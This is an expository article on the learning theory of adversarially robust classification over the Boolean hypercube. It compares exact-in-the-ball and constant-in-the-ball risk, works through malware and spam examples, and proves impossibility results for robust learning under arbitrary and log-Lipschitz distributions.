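# Adversarially robust learning on the Boolean hypercube: when it is feasible and when it is not

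## What is robust learning on the Boolean hypercube?

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data and computing time a machine needs to learn a rule from examples. In adversarially robust learning, a branch of this field, the classifier must give right answers even when an adversary alters its inputs. On the Boolean hypercube {0,1}^n, the set of all n-bit strings, each input is a list of n yes/no answers, and the adversary alters it by flipping some of them. The main question is which families of rules a machine can learn from a reasonable number of examples when the adversary may flip up to ρ bits of each input that the finished classifier receives.

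Malware detection on Android phones fits this description almost exactly. A popular method called DREBIN analyzes an app without running it and records, one bit per item, features such as the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes a competition in which this list had 1,461,078 bits. The attacker starts from a malicious app, may change at most k of those bits, and wins if the detector then classifies the app as harmless.

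The number of bits in which two strings differ is their Hamming distance. The attacker can therefore reach every string within distance k of the original app, a set called the Hamming ball of radius k. Theorists usually write ρ for the radius and call it the perturbation budget. These balls grow fast. A string of 5 bits has 5 neighbours at distance 1 and 10 at distance 2, so its ball of radius 2, counting the string itself, holds 16 of the 32 possible strings. For an app with 1,461,078 bits, the ball of radius 2 holds roughly a trillion strings.

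### Evasion, poisoning and the origin of the question

An attack of this kind comes after training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls altering a deployed model's inputs evasion, and interfering with the training stage, for instance by planting examples, poisoning. A spammer can do either. In experiments by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, the attacker sent messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary English. These entered the training data as spam, so the retrained filter counted ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. The theory of robust learning on the hypercube covers only evasion and assumes that the training examples are clean.

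The question grew out of spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled it as a game between a classifier and a spammer who incurs a penalty for each feature change, and they assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and let the attacker probe the filter with test messages. If the filter flags exactly the messages that meet every yes/no condition on a secret list, an attacker with one flagged message can discover the list in n probes by flipping each of the message's n bits separately and seeing which flips get it through.

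Lowd and Meek also measured how little an attacker has to change. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they trained two common types of filter on half a million Hotmail messages, with just under 290,000 features. An attacker who could test words against the filter got half of the blocked spam through by adding 30 words. An attacker without any feedback could do the same with 150 or fewer by choosing words that are common in normal English and rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them.

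Most people know the problem from images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify every picture they tried with changes the eye can hardly detect. They coined the term "adversarial examples". Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained on different data. Papers on deep networks often date the field from this discovery. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call that a misconception, since the spam work is about ten years older. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the image case, and Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, report that attackers can still get past malware detectors with the spammers' old trick of adding harmless-looking content.

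Attackers mostly add features because removing parts of a malicious program may stop it from working. A Hamming ball therefore overestimates what they can do, since it allows removals and includes bit strings that no working app would produce. A guarantee for the whole ball also covers the real attacker, but a proof that no learner can handle the whole ball leaves open how a learner would fare against someone who can only add features.

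The spam papers dealt with particular filters. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues asked more generally whether any learning algorithm can use a reasonable amount of clean data to produce a classifier that the adversary can rarely beat. They defined "reasonable" using the standard theory of learning without an adversary.

### Learning without an adversary

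That theory is the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The inputs follow an unknown probability distribution D, and an unknown function c, the target, gives each input its true label. The target belongs to a known set of functions, the concept class. The learner receives m inputs drawn independently from D, along with their labels, and outputs a function h, the hypothesis. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) on a fresh input x from D.

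A probably approximately correct (PAC) learner must achieve error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to the allowed error ε, and "probably" to the allowed chance of failure δ. Some chance of failure must be allowed because the training sample may be unrepresentative. For example, a spam filter will not learn much from a week of training mail that happens to contain no spam.

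The sample complexity is the number of examples m that the learner needs for this. Theorists consider it reasonable if it grows no faster than a polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ (textbook definitions also let it grow with the length of the target's description). At n = 100, n³ examples is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30.

Even with enough data to determine a good hypothesis, a learner may have no fast way to find it. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) gives a standard example in which the target is an OR of three terms, each an AND of bits or negated bits. A proper learner, which must output a member of the concept class, cannot learn such functions in polynomial time unless RP = NP. This would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which hardly anyone believes. An improper learner, which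 may output any function, can rewrite the target as an AND of ORs, each of at most three bits or negated bits, and learn it within that larger class in polynomial time.

PAC learning is distribution-free, so the guarantee must hold for every D, as long as training and test inputs both come from D. The definition above also assumes the realizable setting, in which some function in the class has zero error. Noisy labels in real data often break that assumption. In the agnostic setting, the learner's error only has to be within ε of the error of the best function in the class, and the usual bounds on the number of examples rise by a factor of about 1/ε.

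The number of examples needed to learn a class of functions depends on its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each function on 4 bits has a list of positions and outputs 1 exactly when all the bits in those positions are 1. These functions can label the strings 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 in all 16 ways, because a function outputs 0 on one of these strings exactly when its list includes the position of that string's 0. Five strings have 32 possible labellings, but there are only 16 lists, so d = 4. The same argument gives d = n on n bits.

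Up to constant factors, (1/ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) examples are enough for any learner that fits its whole sample, and every learner needs at least (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)). For a finite class of N functions, a simpler upper bound is (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)). There are 2^n lists on n bits, so N = 2^n for that class. With n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, about 7,400 examples are enough, out of about 10^30 possible inputs.

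### The function classes

The rules in that example are monotone conjunctions, a class central to much of the theory. Five other classes come up often. The table gives an example of each on 5 bits, its value at the input 10110 (x1, x3 and x4 are 1), and the single-bit flips that would change that value.

| Class | Rule | Example | Value at 10110 | Flips that change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators | Copy one bit, or its negation | x3 | 1 | bit 3 |
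| Monotone conjunctions | 1 if all listed bits are 1 | x1 ∧ x3 | 1 | bit 1 or 3 |
| Parities | 1 if an odd number of listed bits are 1 | x1 + x3 + x4 mod 2 | 1 | bit 1, 3 or 4 |
| Majorities | 1 if at least half of the listed bits are 1 | majority of x1, x2, x5 | 0 | bit 2 or 5 |
| Decision lists | The answer that goes with the first test that holds | if x2 = 1 then 0; else if x4 = 1 then 1; else 0 | 1 | bit 2 or 4 |
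| Halfspaces | 1 if a weighted sum of bits reaches a threshold | 3x1 − 2x3 + x5 ≥ 2 | 0 | bit 3 or 5 |

Each test in a k-decision list may be a conjunction of up to k bits or negated bits. The list in the table is a 1-decision list. The two spam filters of Lowd and Meek were halfspaces, with one weight for each word or other feature.

Some of these classes contain others. The conjunction x1 ∧ x3 is also the halfspace x1 + x3 ≥ 2 and the decision list "if x1 = 0 then 0; else if x3 = 0 then 0; else 1". Majorities are halfspaces with equal weights. A proof that no algorithm can learn monotone conjunctions from a given number of examples therefore also applies to decision lists and halfspaces. Parities on two or more bits are not halfspaces, because no weighted sum of x1 and x2 separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11.

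### Learning a conjunction by elimination

The standard algorithm for monotone conjunctions starts with all n variables in the hypothesis. For each positive example, it deletes every variable that is 0 in that example, because such a variable cannot be in the target. It ignores negative examples. Let the target be c = x1 ∧ x3 on 5 bits and the sample have four examples.

| Example | Label | Hypothesis afterwards |
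|---|---|---|
| (start) | | x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 ∧ x5 |
| 11110 | 1 | x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 |
| 01110 | 0 | no change |
| 11101 | 1 | x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 |
| 11000 | 0 | no change |

The result, h = x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3, classifies all four examples correctly. It still contains x2, which is not in the target but happened to be 1 in both positive examples. If label 1 means malware, x2 might be permission to read the phone's contacts, which both malicious apps in the sample requested. The algorithm never deletes a variable that belongs in the target, so h can err only by outputting 0 when the true label is 1.

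On the test input 11100, both h and c give 1, so the classifier is right. Flipping the second bit produces 10100, on which the target c still gives 1 but h gives 0, so the malicious app gets through.

The attacker had to remove a feature to do this, because adding features can never turn a monotone conjunction from 1 to 0. Herzog and colleagues design their detector on the same principle, so that adding features never lowers its score. The adversary in the hypercube theory can flip bits in either direction, so monotonicity does not protect against it.

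Ordinary error can be much lower than the error an adversary can cause by flipping one bit. If all 32 strings are equally likely, h disagrees with c on only 4 of them, those with x1 = x3 = 1 and x2 = 0. But 16 of the 32 strings, including those four, are within one flip of a disagreement, so the adversary can raise the error from 1/8 to 1/2.

In this small case, more data easily fixes the problem. Each further random example removes x2 with probability 1/8, so after 40 of them x2 remains with probability below 0.5%. Once x2 is gone, h and c are the same function, so no flip can make them disagree. With longer conjunctions, positive examples become rarer, and it is no longer obvious that a polynomial number of examples is enough.

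Gourdeau and colleagues define this formally for a fixed budget ρ, which may grow with n, and a family of distributions. A class is efficiently ρ-robustly learnable if some algorithm, given a number of clean examples polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, outputs a hypothesis with robust risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Robust risk is the probability that the ball of radius ρ around a random input contains a string on which the hypothesis is wrong. "Wrong" can mean two things here, because changing the bits may also change the true label. The definition allows improper learners and doesn't limit computation time, so if a class is not efficiently robustly learnable, polynomially many examples are not enough to learn it robustly.

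## What counts as an error on a perturbed input?

If the target is again x1 ∧ x3 and label 1 means malware, the app 11100 is malicious. Removing its third feature turns it into 11000, which the target labels harmless. A classifier that outputs 1 on 11100 and 0 on 11000 is right both times, but the attacker has changed its answer by flipping one bit. Theorists disagree on whether to count this as an error.

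### The two risks

Let x be a random input from D, and let B_ρ(x) be the Hamming ball around it. The adversary picks a string z in this ball, and the question is which label h(z) has to match. For the exact-in-the-ball risk it is the true label of z:

R^E_ρ(h, c) = Pr over x from D [ h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in B_ρ(x) ]

For the constant-in-the-ball risk it is the true label of the original input x:

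R^C_ρ(h, c) = Pr over x from D [ h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in B_ρ(x) ]

With ρ = 0, both are the ordinary error.

Each definition has several names. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the exact-in-the-ball version error-region risk, because the adversary succeeds by moving x into the error region, the set of inputs on which h and c disagree. They call the constant-in-the-ball version corrupted-instance risk (others write "corrupted-input"), because the classifier has to recover the label of x from a corrupted copy. They also describe prediction-change risk, which compares h(z) with h(x) and ignores the true labels. All three are still in use, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines a version of each.

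The choice of definition can reverse a ranking of classifiers. The table compares three classifiers on 5-bit inputs, where all 32 strings are equally likely, the target is x1 ∧ x3, and the adversary can flip one bit. The elimination algorithm produced the hypothesis x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 from four examples.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Exact-in-the-ball risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|---|
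| x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 ∧ x3 (the target) | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Always 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Removing x2 from the hypothesis would cut the exact-in-the-ball risk from 1/2 to 0 and raise the constant-in-the-ball risk from 1/2 to 3/4. A detector that never flags anything ranks best by one measure and worst by the other.

### Four tests

Gourdeau compares the two definitions on four points.

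| Test | Exact-in-the-ball | Constant-in-the-ball |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target have zero risk against itself? | Always | Only if the adversary cannot change the true label |
| Does the target minimise the risk? | Always | Not always |
| Can the learner compute the risk on its sample from the labels alone? | No | Yes |
| What minimises the risk when ρ reaches n? | The target only | A constant function |

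If h = c, the two agree on every input, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 0 for every budget. The constant-in-the-ball risk can still be large. Suppose c is a conjunction of k variables, inputs are uniformly distributed, and the adversary can flip one bit. A fraction 1/2^k of inputs are positive, and flipping any of the k variables makes them negative. Another k/2^k have exactly one of these variables equal to 0, and flipping it makes them positive. The constant-in-the-ball risk of c is therefore (k+1)/2^k, which is 1/2 for k = 3. With two flips and k = 3, it is 7/8.

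Targets in other classes can also have high risk against themselves. A decision list that begins "if x2 = 1 then 0; else if x4 = 1 then 1" has a risk of at least 1/2 against itself, because whenever x4 = 1, flipping x2 changes the answer. For a parity on a non-empty list of bits, flipping any listed bit changes the label of every input, so the parity's risk against itself is 1 under every distribution.

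For a conjunction, the classifier that always outputs 0 has the lowest possible constant-in-the-ball risk. It is wrong exactly on the positive inputs, whatever the budget, so for three variables its risk is 1/8, against 1/2 for the target. No classifier can do better, because each positive input x can be paired with the negative input x′ that differs from it only in the conjunction's first variable. Each lies in the other's ball, so for neither to count as an error, h(x) would have to equal both c(x) and c(x′), which are different. Every pair therefore contains at least one error. With k variables, the positive inputs are a fraction 1/2^k of all inputs, and each is in its own pair, so every classifier has risk at least 1/2^k. The same pairing for a parity covers the whole hypercube, so every classifier has risk at least 1/2 there, and a constant one achieves it.

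For long conjunctions, all these numbers are small. With k = 20, the target's risk at one flip is about 0.00002, but that is still 21 times the risk of "always 0", which is about 0.000001.

If a learner outputs a non-constant monotone conjunction h and ρ is at least 1, then h is wrong on every positive example x under the constant-in-the-ball definition. This holds for every target and every distribution. If h(x) = 0, h is wrong even without a perturbation. If h(x) = 1, flipping any bit that appears in h changes its output to 0.

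A learner can compute the constant-in-the-ball risk on its sample, because checking an example (x, y) requires only the example and the learner's own hypothesis h. Suppose h is a non-constant conjunction. If y = 0, the example counts as an error when at most ρ of the bits that h lists are 0 in x. If y = 1, the example always counts as an error. In the sample from the elimination example (11110 and 11101 positive, 01110 and 11000 negative), the target x1 ∧ x3 gets all four examples wrong with ρ = 1. The conjunction of all five variables gets only the two positives wrong, and no conjunction does better. A learner that minimised this count could therefore return the conjunction of all five variables, which is the hypothesis elimination starts with before it has seen any data.

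The exact-in-the-ball risk depends on the true labels of strings that are not in the sample, such as 10110, which x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 misclassifies. A learner with only random examples cannot look up these labels, so it cannot measure the risk, but a theorem may still bound it.

When the adversary's budget ρ equals n, every ball is the whole hypercube. A single disagreement with the target then gives exact-in-the-ball risk 1, so the learner has to find the target exactly. Under the other definition, every non-constant hypothesis has risk 1, so the best hypothesis outputs the more common label everywhere.

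Diochnos and colleagues tested how much the choice of definition matters for a learner by measuring how many bit flips an adversary needs, on average, to cause an error in the output of the elimination algorithm. They used 100 bits, 7,232 uniformly random examples per run and 500 runs for each target length. A random string almost never satisfies a target of 20 or more variables, so the sample nearly always contained no positive examples and the hypothesis kept all 100 variables. For these hypotheses, an error took about 50 flips by the constant-in-the-ball measure. By the exact-in-the-ball measure, it took about half as many flips as the target had variables, or roughly 10 for a target of 20. For targets of up to 8 variables, the algorithm found the target every time, so no number of flips could cause an exact-in-the-ball error. By the constant-in-the-ball measure, a perfectly learned target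 of 8 variables still took only about 4 flips, far fewer than the 50 for a hypothesis that had learned nothing.

### When the definitions agree

If c is constant on the ball around x, then c(z) = c(x) for every z in the ball, so comparing h(z) with either label gives the same result. The two risks can therefore differ only because of inputs from which the adversary can reach a different true label. Such inputs have probability R^C_ρ(c, c), the target's own constant-in-the-ball risk, so the two risks of any hypothesis differ by at most that amount. For a conjunction of 20 variables under the uniform distribution, this bound is 0.00002 at one flip but 0.59 at ten flips, where it is of little use.

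The gap vanishes under a margin condition, which requires that inputs within ρ flips of a different true label have probability zero. A distribution that gives every string some probability, such as the uniform distribution, meets this condition only if the target is constant. Otherwise, some two neighbouring strings have different labels, and by the pairing argument, for every h, at least one of them counts as an error.

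Either risk can be larger than the other. The target has exact-in-the-ball risk 0 but often has positive constant-in-the-ball risk. To see that the exact-in-the-ball risk can also be larger, suppose D gives probability 1/2 each to 00000 and 11111, the target is x1 ∧ x3, h is the majority of all five bits, and the adversary can flip one bit. One flip doesn't change the majority of either input, so h has constant-in-the-ball risk 0. But flipping the first bit of 11111 changes the true label to 0 while h still outputs 1, so h has exact-in-the-ball risk 1/2.

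### Stability or fidelity

The constant-in-the-ball definition suits problems where the classes lie far apart. A small change to a photograph of a boat cannot make it a photograph of a dog, so a classifier that changes its answer must be wrong on one of the two images. The definition also works without a target function, so it allows for noisy labels. Most general sample bounds use it, including the O(d/ε) bound in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026). In such work, "realizable" usually means that some function has zero constant-in-the-ball risk, which is a much stronger assumption than that the class contains a target function.

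Often this is the only definition people can apply. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) uses it for rule lists on binary features because the true labels of the altered inputs are unknown. The paper concludes that balanced datasets are unlikely to permit robust models of this kind, but this conclusion depends heavily on the definition, which favours constant answers. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, a rule list identical to the target has zero risk however balanced the classes are.

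Handwritten digits are a harder case, since a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that still labels it 3 is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens within the perturbation budgets that researchers use. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also attacked a model whose output provably matched the original label on 87% of test images when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. They altered digits by hand within that limit until people read them differently. The model's labels matched those of human labellers on only 12% of the altered images. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even when the image had become a different digit.

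The same weakness appears in the malware example. Adding the first feature to the harmless app 00110 gives 10110, which is malicious according to the target x1 ∧ x3, but the hypothesis x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 still outputs 0. Only the exact-in-the-ball definition counts this as an error. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer it because they want the adversary's power to come from making the hypothesis and target differ. Under the uniform distribution, many inputs lie near the boundary between the labels, so behaviour there matters. The exact-in-the-ball definition is the right choice for the results on learning conjunctions, parities and decision lists, because the other definition would penalise a learner even for learning the target exactly.

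A compromise is to forbid the adversary from changing the true label. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, count a perturbation as an error only if the classifier was right on x, the true label stays the same and the classifier's answer becomes wrong. They proved that robustness and accuracy do not conflict under this definition, because the most accurate possible classifier also minimises any weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk. With the constant-in-the-ball definition, they needed a margin condition to prove this. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise requires perturbations to keep the true label. The drawback is that neither definition covers the altered digits or the app 10110, where the true label changes but the classifier's answer does not.

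### Letting the budget vary with the input

In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), Chowdhury and Urner argue that robustness and accuracy conflict because the same radius is used for all inputs. Their workshop version, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), gives an example of well-separated classes in which a radius slightly too large makes the most robust and the most accurate classifier disagree on half of all inputs. They propose requiring h to be constant around x only as far as the most accurate possible classifier is. In the realizable setting, that classifier is the target.

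For the target x1 ∧ x3, this means that h must keep its answer under any single flip of 00010, where both listed bits are 0. It need not do so for 10010, or for any positive input, because one flip can change the true label. For a parity on a non-empty list, one flip can change the true label of every input, so the adaptive risk is just the ordinary error. The proposal removes the conflict with accuracy, but on the hypercube it can require very little robustness.

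A learner does not know the true distance to the boundary, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate it from the sample, for instance as half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. For real-valued inputs with noiseless labels, they proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random points from balls of this radius around the examples still converges to zero ordinary error.

### Robust learnability, formally

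The hypercube theory mostly uses the exact-in-the-ball risk with a fixed budget. Let C_n be the set of possible targets on n bits, 𝒟_n the set of permitted distributions, and ρ(n) the budget. In the version of Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, an algorithm efficiently ρ-robustly learns the class if there is a polynomial p with the following property. For every n, every target c in C_n, every distribution D in 𝒟_n and all ε, δ > 0, whenever the algorithm receives

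m ≥ p(n, 1/ε, 1/δ, size(c))

independent examples from D with labels from c, it outputs a hypothesis h such that

Pr over the sample [ R^E_ρ(n)(h, c) < ε ] > 1 − δ.

Here size(c) is the length of the target's description. The hypothesis h must be computable in polynomial time. The same polynomial must work for all targets and permitted distributions. The definition is distribution-free if 𝒟_n contains every distribution on n bits. If an algorithm finds the target exactly from polynomially many examples with probability above 1 − δ, it meets the definition for every budget.

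Proofs that no such algorithm exists rely on a triangle inequality. For any functions c1, c2 and h, and any distribution,

R^E_ρ(c1, c2) ≤ R^E_ρ(h, c1) + R^E_ρ(h, c2).

To prove it, take any input x whose ball contains a string z with c1(z) ≠ c2(z). The bit h(z) can't equal both values, so h disagrees with c1 or c2 at z, and x counts in at least one term on the right. The inequality follows because the probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

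The constant-in-the-ball risk does not satisfy this inequality. Let c1 and c2 be the same conjunction of three variables, and let h always output 0. Under the uniform distribution with one flip allowed, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

To prove a lower bound, one looks for two targets that agree on the sample but have a large exact-in-the-ball risk against each other. The conjunctions x1 ∧ x3 and x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 give the same labels to all four examples in the elimination sample, and their risk against each other is 1/2 when the adversary can flip at most one bit. Any hypothesis a learner outputs from that sample therefore has risk at least 1/4 against one of the two.

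## Can a class be learned robustly under every data distribution?

PAC learning works under every data distribution, but robust learning in the exact-in-the-ball sense almost never does, even when the adversary can flip only one bit. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that a concept class is efficiently robustly learnable under every distribution if and only if it is trivial. A class is trivial if, for each n, it has at most two functions on n bits and, when there are two, they differ on every input.

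The class containing only x3 and "not x3" is trivial, and so is the class containing only the two constant functions. In either class, a single labelled example identifies the target under any distribution. Very few other classes are trivial, and dictators, monotone conjunctions, parities, majorities, decision lists and halfspaces are all non-trivial once inputs have at least two bits. A larger adversary budget doesn't make these classes robustly learnable under every distribution, because a ball of radius 1 lies inside every larger ball with the same centre.

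### Two features that always agree

The proof is easiest for dictators, the functions that copy one bit or its negation. Let D be a distribution in which the first two bits of every input are equal and all other bits are independent fair coin flips. Let c1 copy the first bit and c2 the second, and toss a fair coin to choose which one is the target.

Every training example gets the same label from c1 as from c2, so the sample contains no information about the coin toss, however large it is. But flipping the first bit of any input makes the first two bits unequal, and then c1 and c2 disagree. Their exact-in-the-ball risk against each other is therefore 1. By the triangle inequality, every hypothesis h satisfies

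R^E_1(h, c1) + R^E_1(h, c2) ≥ R^E_1(c1, c2) = 1.

The learner's output depends only on the sample, which looks the same for both targets. Its expected risk, averaged over the coin toss, is therefore at least 1/2, so the expected risk is at least 1/2 for at least one of the targets.

This contradicts the definition of robust learning. With ε = δ = 1/4, a robust learner's risk would be below 1/4 except with probability below 1/4. Since risk is at most 1, the learner's expected risk would be below 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for both targets.

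With three bits, only the inputs 000, 001, 110 and 111 occur, each with probability 1/4. The table lists four hypotheses that classify all of them correctly.

| Hypothesis | Ordinary error | Robust risk if the target is x1 | Robust risk if the target is x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 ∧ x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 if x3 = 0, otherwise x2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The cautious choice x1 ∧ x2 is the worst of the four. It outputs 0 on both 100 and 010, while each target outputs 1 on one of them. In this example, if h differs from the target on any of the eight strings, even one that never occurs, its risk is at least 1/2, because the ball around each string has probability 1/2.

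For a malware detector, the two bits might be permission to send text messages and a call to the function that sends them. If every app in the data has both or neither, a learner can't tell which of the two makes an app malicious, however much data it sees. If the learner guesses wrong, an attacker who can change one bit without changing the other can exploit the mistake.

### Every non-trivial class

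The same idea works for any non-trivial class. Such a class contains two functions c1 and c2 that agree on some input and disagree on another. If we move from the first input to the second by flipping one bit at a time, we must reach a string z where c1 and c2 agree but the next flip gives a string where they disagree.

The quickest way to finish the argument is to put all the probability on z. The learner then sees only z, with a label that fits both targets, and the targets' robust risk against each other is 1. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of argument with the all-zeros string. For a budget of one flip, the two targets can be x1 and x1 ∧ x2. Both output 0 on the all-zeros string, but flipping the first bit makes them disagree.

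One might blame this on the strings that have probability zero. The 2019 proof avoids them by using a distribution that gives every string some probability. Let I be the set of bits that can affect c1 or c2. The bits of an input x are independent, with

Pr[x_i = z_i] = 1 − η for i in I, and 1/2 for all other bits.

Here η = 2^(−ω(log n)), where ω(log n) is any function that grows faster than log n. So η is superpolynomially small, meaning it eventually falls below 1/n^k for every fixed k. One example is η = 2^(−(log₂ n)²).

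The proof then has three steps.

1. An input matches z on all of I with probability (1 − η)^|I|, which is at least 1 − nη. On such an input c1 and c2 agree, because the other bits don't affect them. All m training examples are of this kind with probability at least 1 − mnη. If m is polynomial in n, this tends to 1.
2. From any input that matches z on I, one flip leads to a disagreement between c1 and c2. Their risk against each other is therefore at least 1 − nη, which also tends to 1.
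3. When c1 and c2 agree on the whole sample, the learner cannot tell which one is the target. By the triangle inequality, its expected risk, averaged over a random choice between them, is at least ½(1 − mnη)(1 − nη), which tends to 1/2.

For example, the conjunctions x1 ∧ x3 and x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 on 100 bits both output 1 on a string z that begins with 111, but they disagree if its second bit is flipped. The relevant bits are the first three. With η = 2^(−(log₂ 100)²), or about 5 × 10^(−14), the chance that any of a million examples doesn't begin with 111 is below one in six million.

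With this distribution, the learner would eventually see the inputs that separate the two targets, but it would need more than polynomially many examples. If all the probability is on z, no sample is large enough. Gourdeau and colleagues stress that unlimited computing time doesn't help in either case. Knowing the distribution in advance doesn't help either, because the argument covers every way of choosing h from the sample. Gourdeau notes that the argument also applies to other input spaces, such as vectors of real numbers.

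### Why ordinary learning escapes

A PAC learner's training examples and test inputs come from the same distribution. If the inputs on which two targets differ have substantial total probability, a moderately large sample will probably include one of them. If their total probability is tiny, confusing the targets adds almost no error.

In the example with 100 bits, suppose the target is x1 ∧ x3. Nearly every training example begins with 111 and has label 1. Given a few dozen examples, the elimination algorithm almost certainly deletes the 97 other variables and outputs x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3. This hypothesis is wrong only on inputs with x1 = x3 = 1 and x2 = 0, so its ordinary error is about 5 × 10^(−14). Its robust risk is almost 1, because the adversary can turn nearly any input into a misclassified one by flipping the second bit.

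The ordinary error is the probability of the error region, and the robust risk is the probability of its ρ-expansion, the set of all inputs within ρ bit flips of that region. A sample can show that the error region has small probability, but under some distributions its expansion still covers nearly everything. A finite VC dimension therefore does not guarantee robust learning under every distribution. For example, the class containing only x1 and x2 has VC dimension 1, and about 530 examples are enough to learn it in the ordinary sense with ε = δ = 0.01. But when the two bits always agree, no number of examples is enough to learn it robustly.

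The impossibility depends on the choice of risk and on the learner having only random examples. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) prove that, under the constant-in-the-ball risk, classes of finite VC dimension are learnable under every distribution. A learner that could query the label of the point 100 could identify the dictator from that label.

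### Are these distributions too artificial?

Gourdeau concedes that the distribution behind the theorem is unnatural and raises a further objection to duplicated features. If two bits are equal in every real input, an input where they differ may be meaningless. For example, if a form records "adult" in one bit and "aged 18 or over" in another, a record with a 1 in the first and a 0 in the second describes nobody, so it has no true label. It may be unfair to expect a classifier to label such a record correctly, and it is unclear how anyone would measure whether it did.

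Some practical evidence suggests that artificial inputs cause trouble. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, cite experiments by Lang and Baum in which a learning algorithm composed images of handwritten characters and asked people to label them. Many of the images looked meaningless to the labelers.

The objection is convincing when one feature repeats another. It is weaker for malware, where an app can request permission to send text messages without sending any. Such an app still runs and is either malicious or benign, even if the training data contain nothing like it. Ignoring the classifier's errors on all unfamiliar combinations of features would include ignoring them on the inputs that an attacker has most reason to build.

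In their 2019 paper, Gourdeau and colleagues suggested that correctness throughout a ball may be too strong a requirement, but they kept it and restricted the distributions.

### Log-Lipschitz distributions

A distribution D on {0,1}^n is α-log-Lipschitz, for a number α ≥ 1, if any two strings x and x′ that differ in one bit satisfy

|log D(x) − log D(x′)| ≤ log α.

Flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a factor of α, so flipping s bits changes it by at most a factor of α^s. For example, with α = 2, flipping log₂ n bits changes it by at most a factor of n. In the theorems, α is a constant independent of n.

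Awasthi and colleagues introduced these distributions to learning theory under the name "locally α-smooth". They were studying learners that may ask for the labels of strings close to the training data, and they took an input's frequency as a sign of how natural it is. A doctor may find a patient record that a learner invents from scratch to be gibberish, but can probably still make a diagnosis from a real record with a few entries changed. Log-Lipschitz distributions reflect this idea because strings close to a common string cannot be extremely rare.

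The uniform distribution is log-Lipschitz with α = 1. A product distribution, in which the bits are independent, is α-log-Lipschitz if each bit is 1 with probability between 1/(1+α) and α/(1+α). For α = 3, this range is 1/4 to 3/4.

Log-Lipschitz distributions also allow some dependence between bits. Suppose the first bit is a fair coin flip, the second equals it with probability q > 1/2, and the rest are independent fair coin flips. This distribution is log-Lipschitz with α = q/(1 − q), which is 9 for q = 0.9 and 99 for q = 0.99. As q approaches 1, α grows without limit, and at q = 1 the distribution is the one that made dictators unlearnable. Mixtures of α-log-Lipschitz distributions are also α-log-Lipschitz. For example, if malicious and harmless apps each follow an α-log-Lipschitz product distribution, the combined data do too, except that the features are no longer independent.

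The proofs rely mainly on a bound for the probability that s chosen bits take given values:

(1/(1+α))^s ≤ Pr[the s bits take the given values] ≤ (α/(1+α))^s.

Flipping one bit of a string changes the string's probability by at most a factor of α. If p is the probability that the bit has value b, summing over all strings with that value gives p ≤ α(1 − p), so p ≤ α/(1+α). The same bound for the opposite value gives p ≥ 1/(1+α). Conditional on the values of some bits, the distribution of the remaining bits is still α-log-Lipschitz, so the argument applies to each bit in turn, and multiplying the bounds gives the result for s bits.

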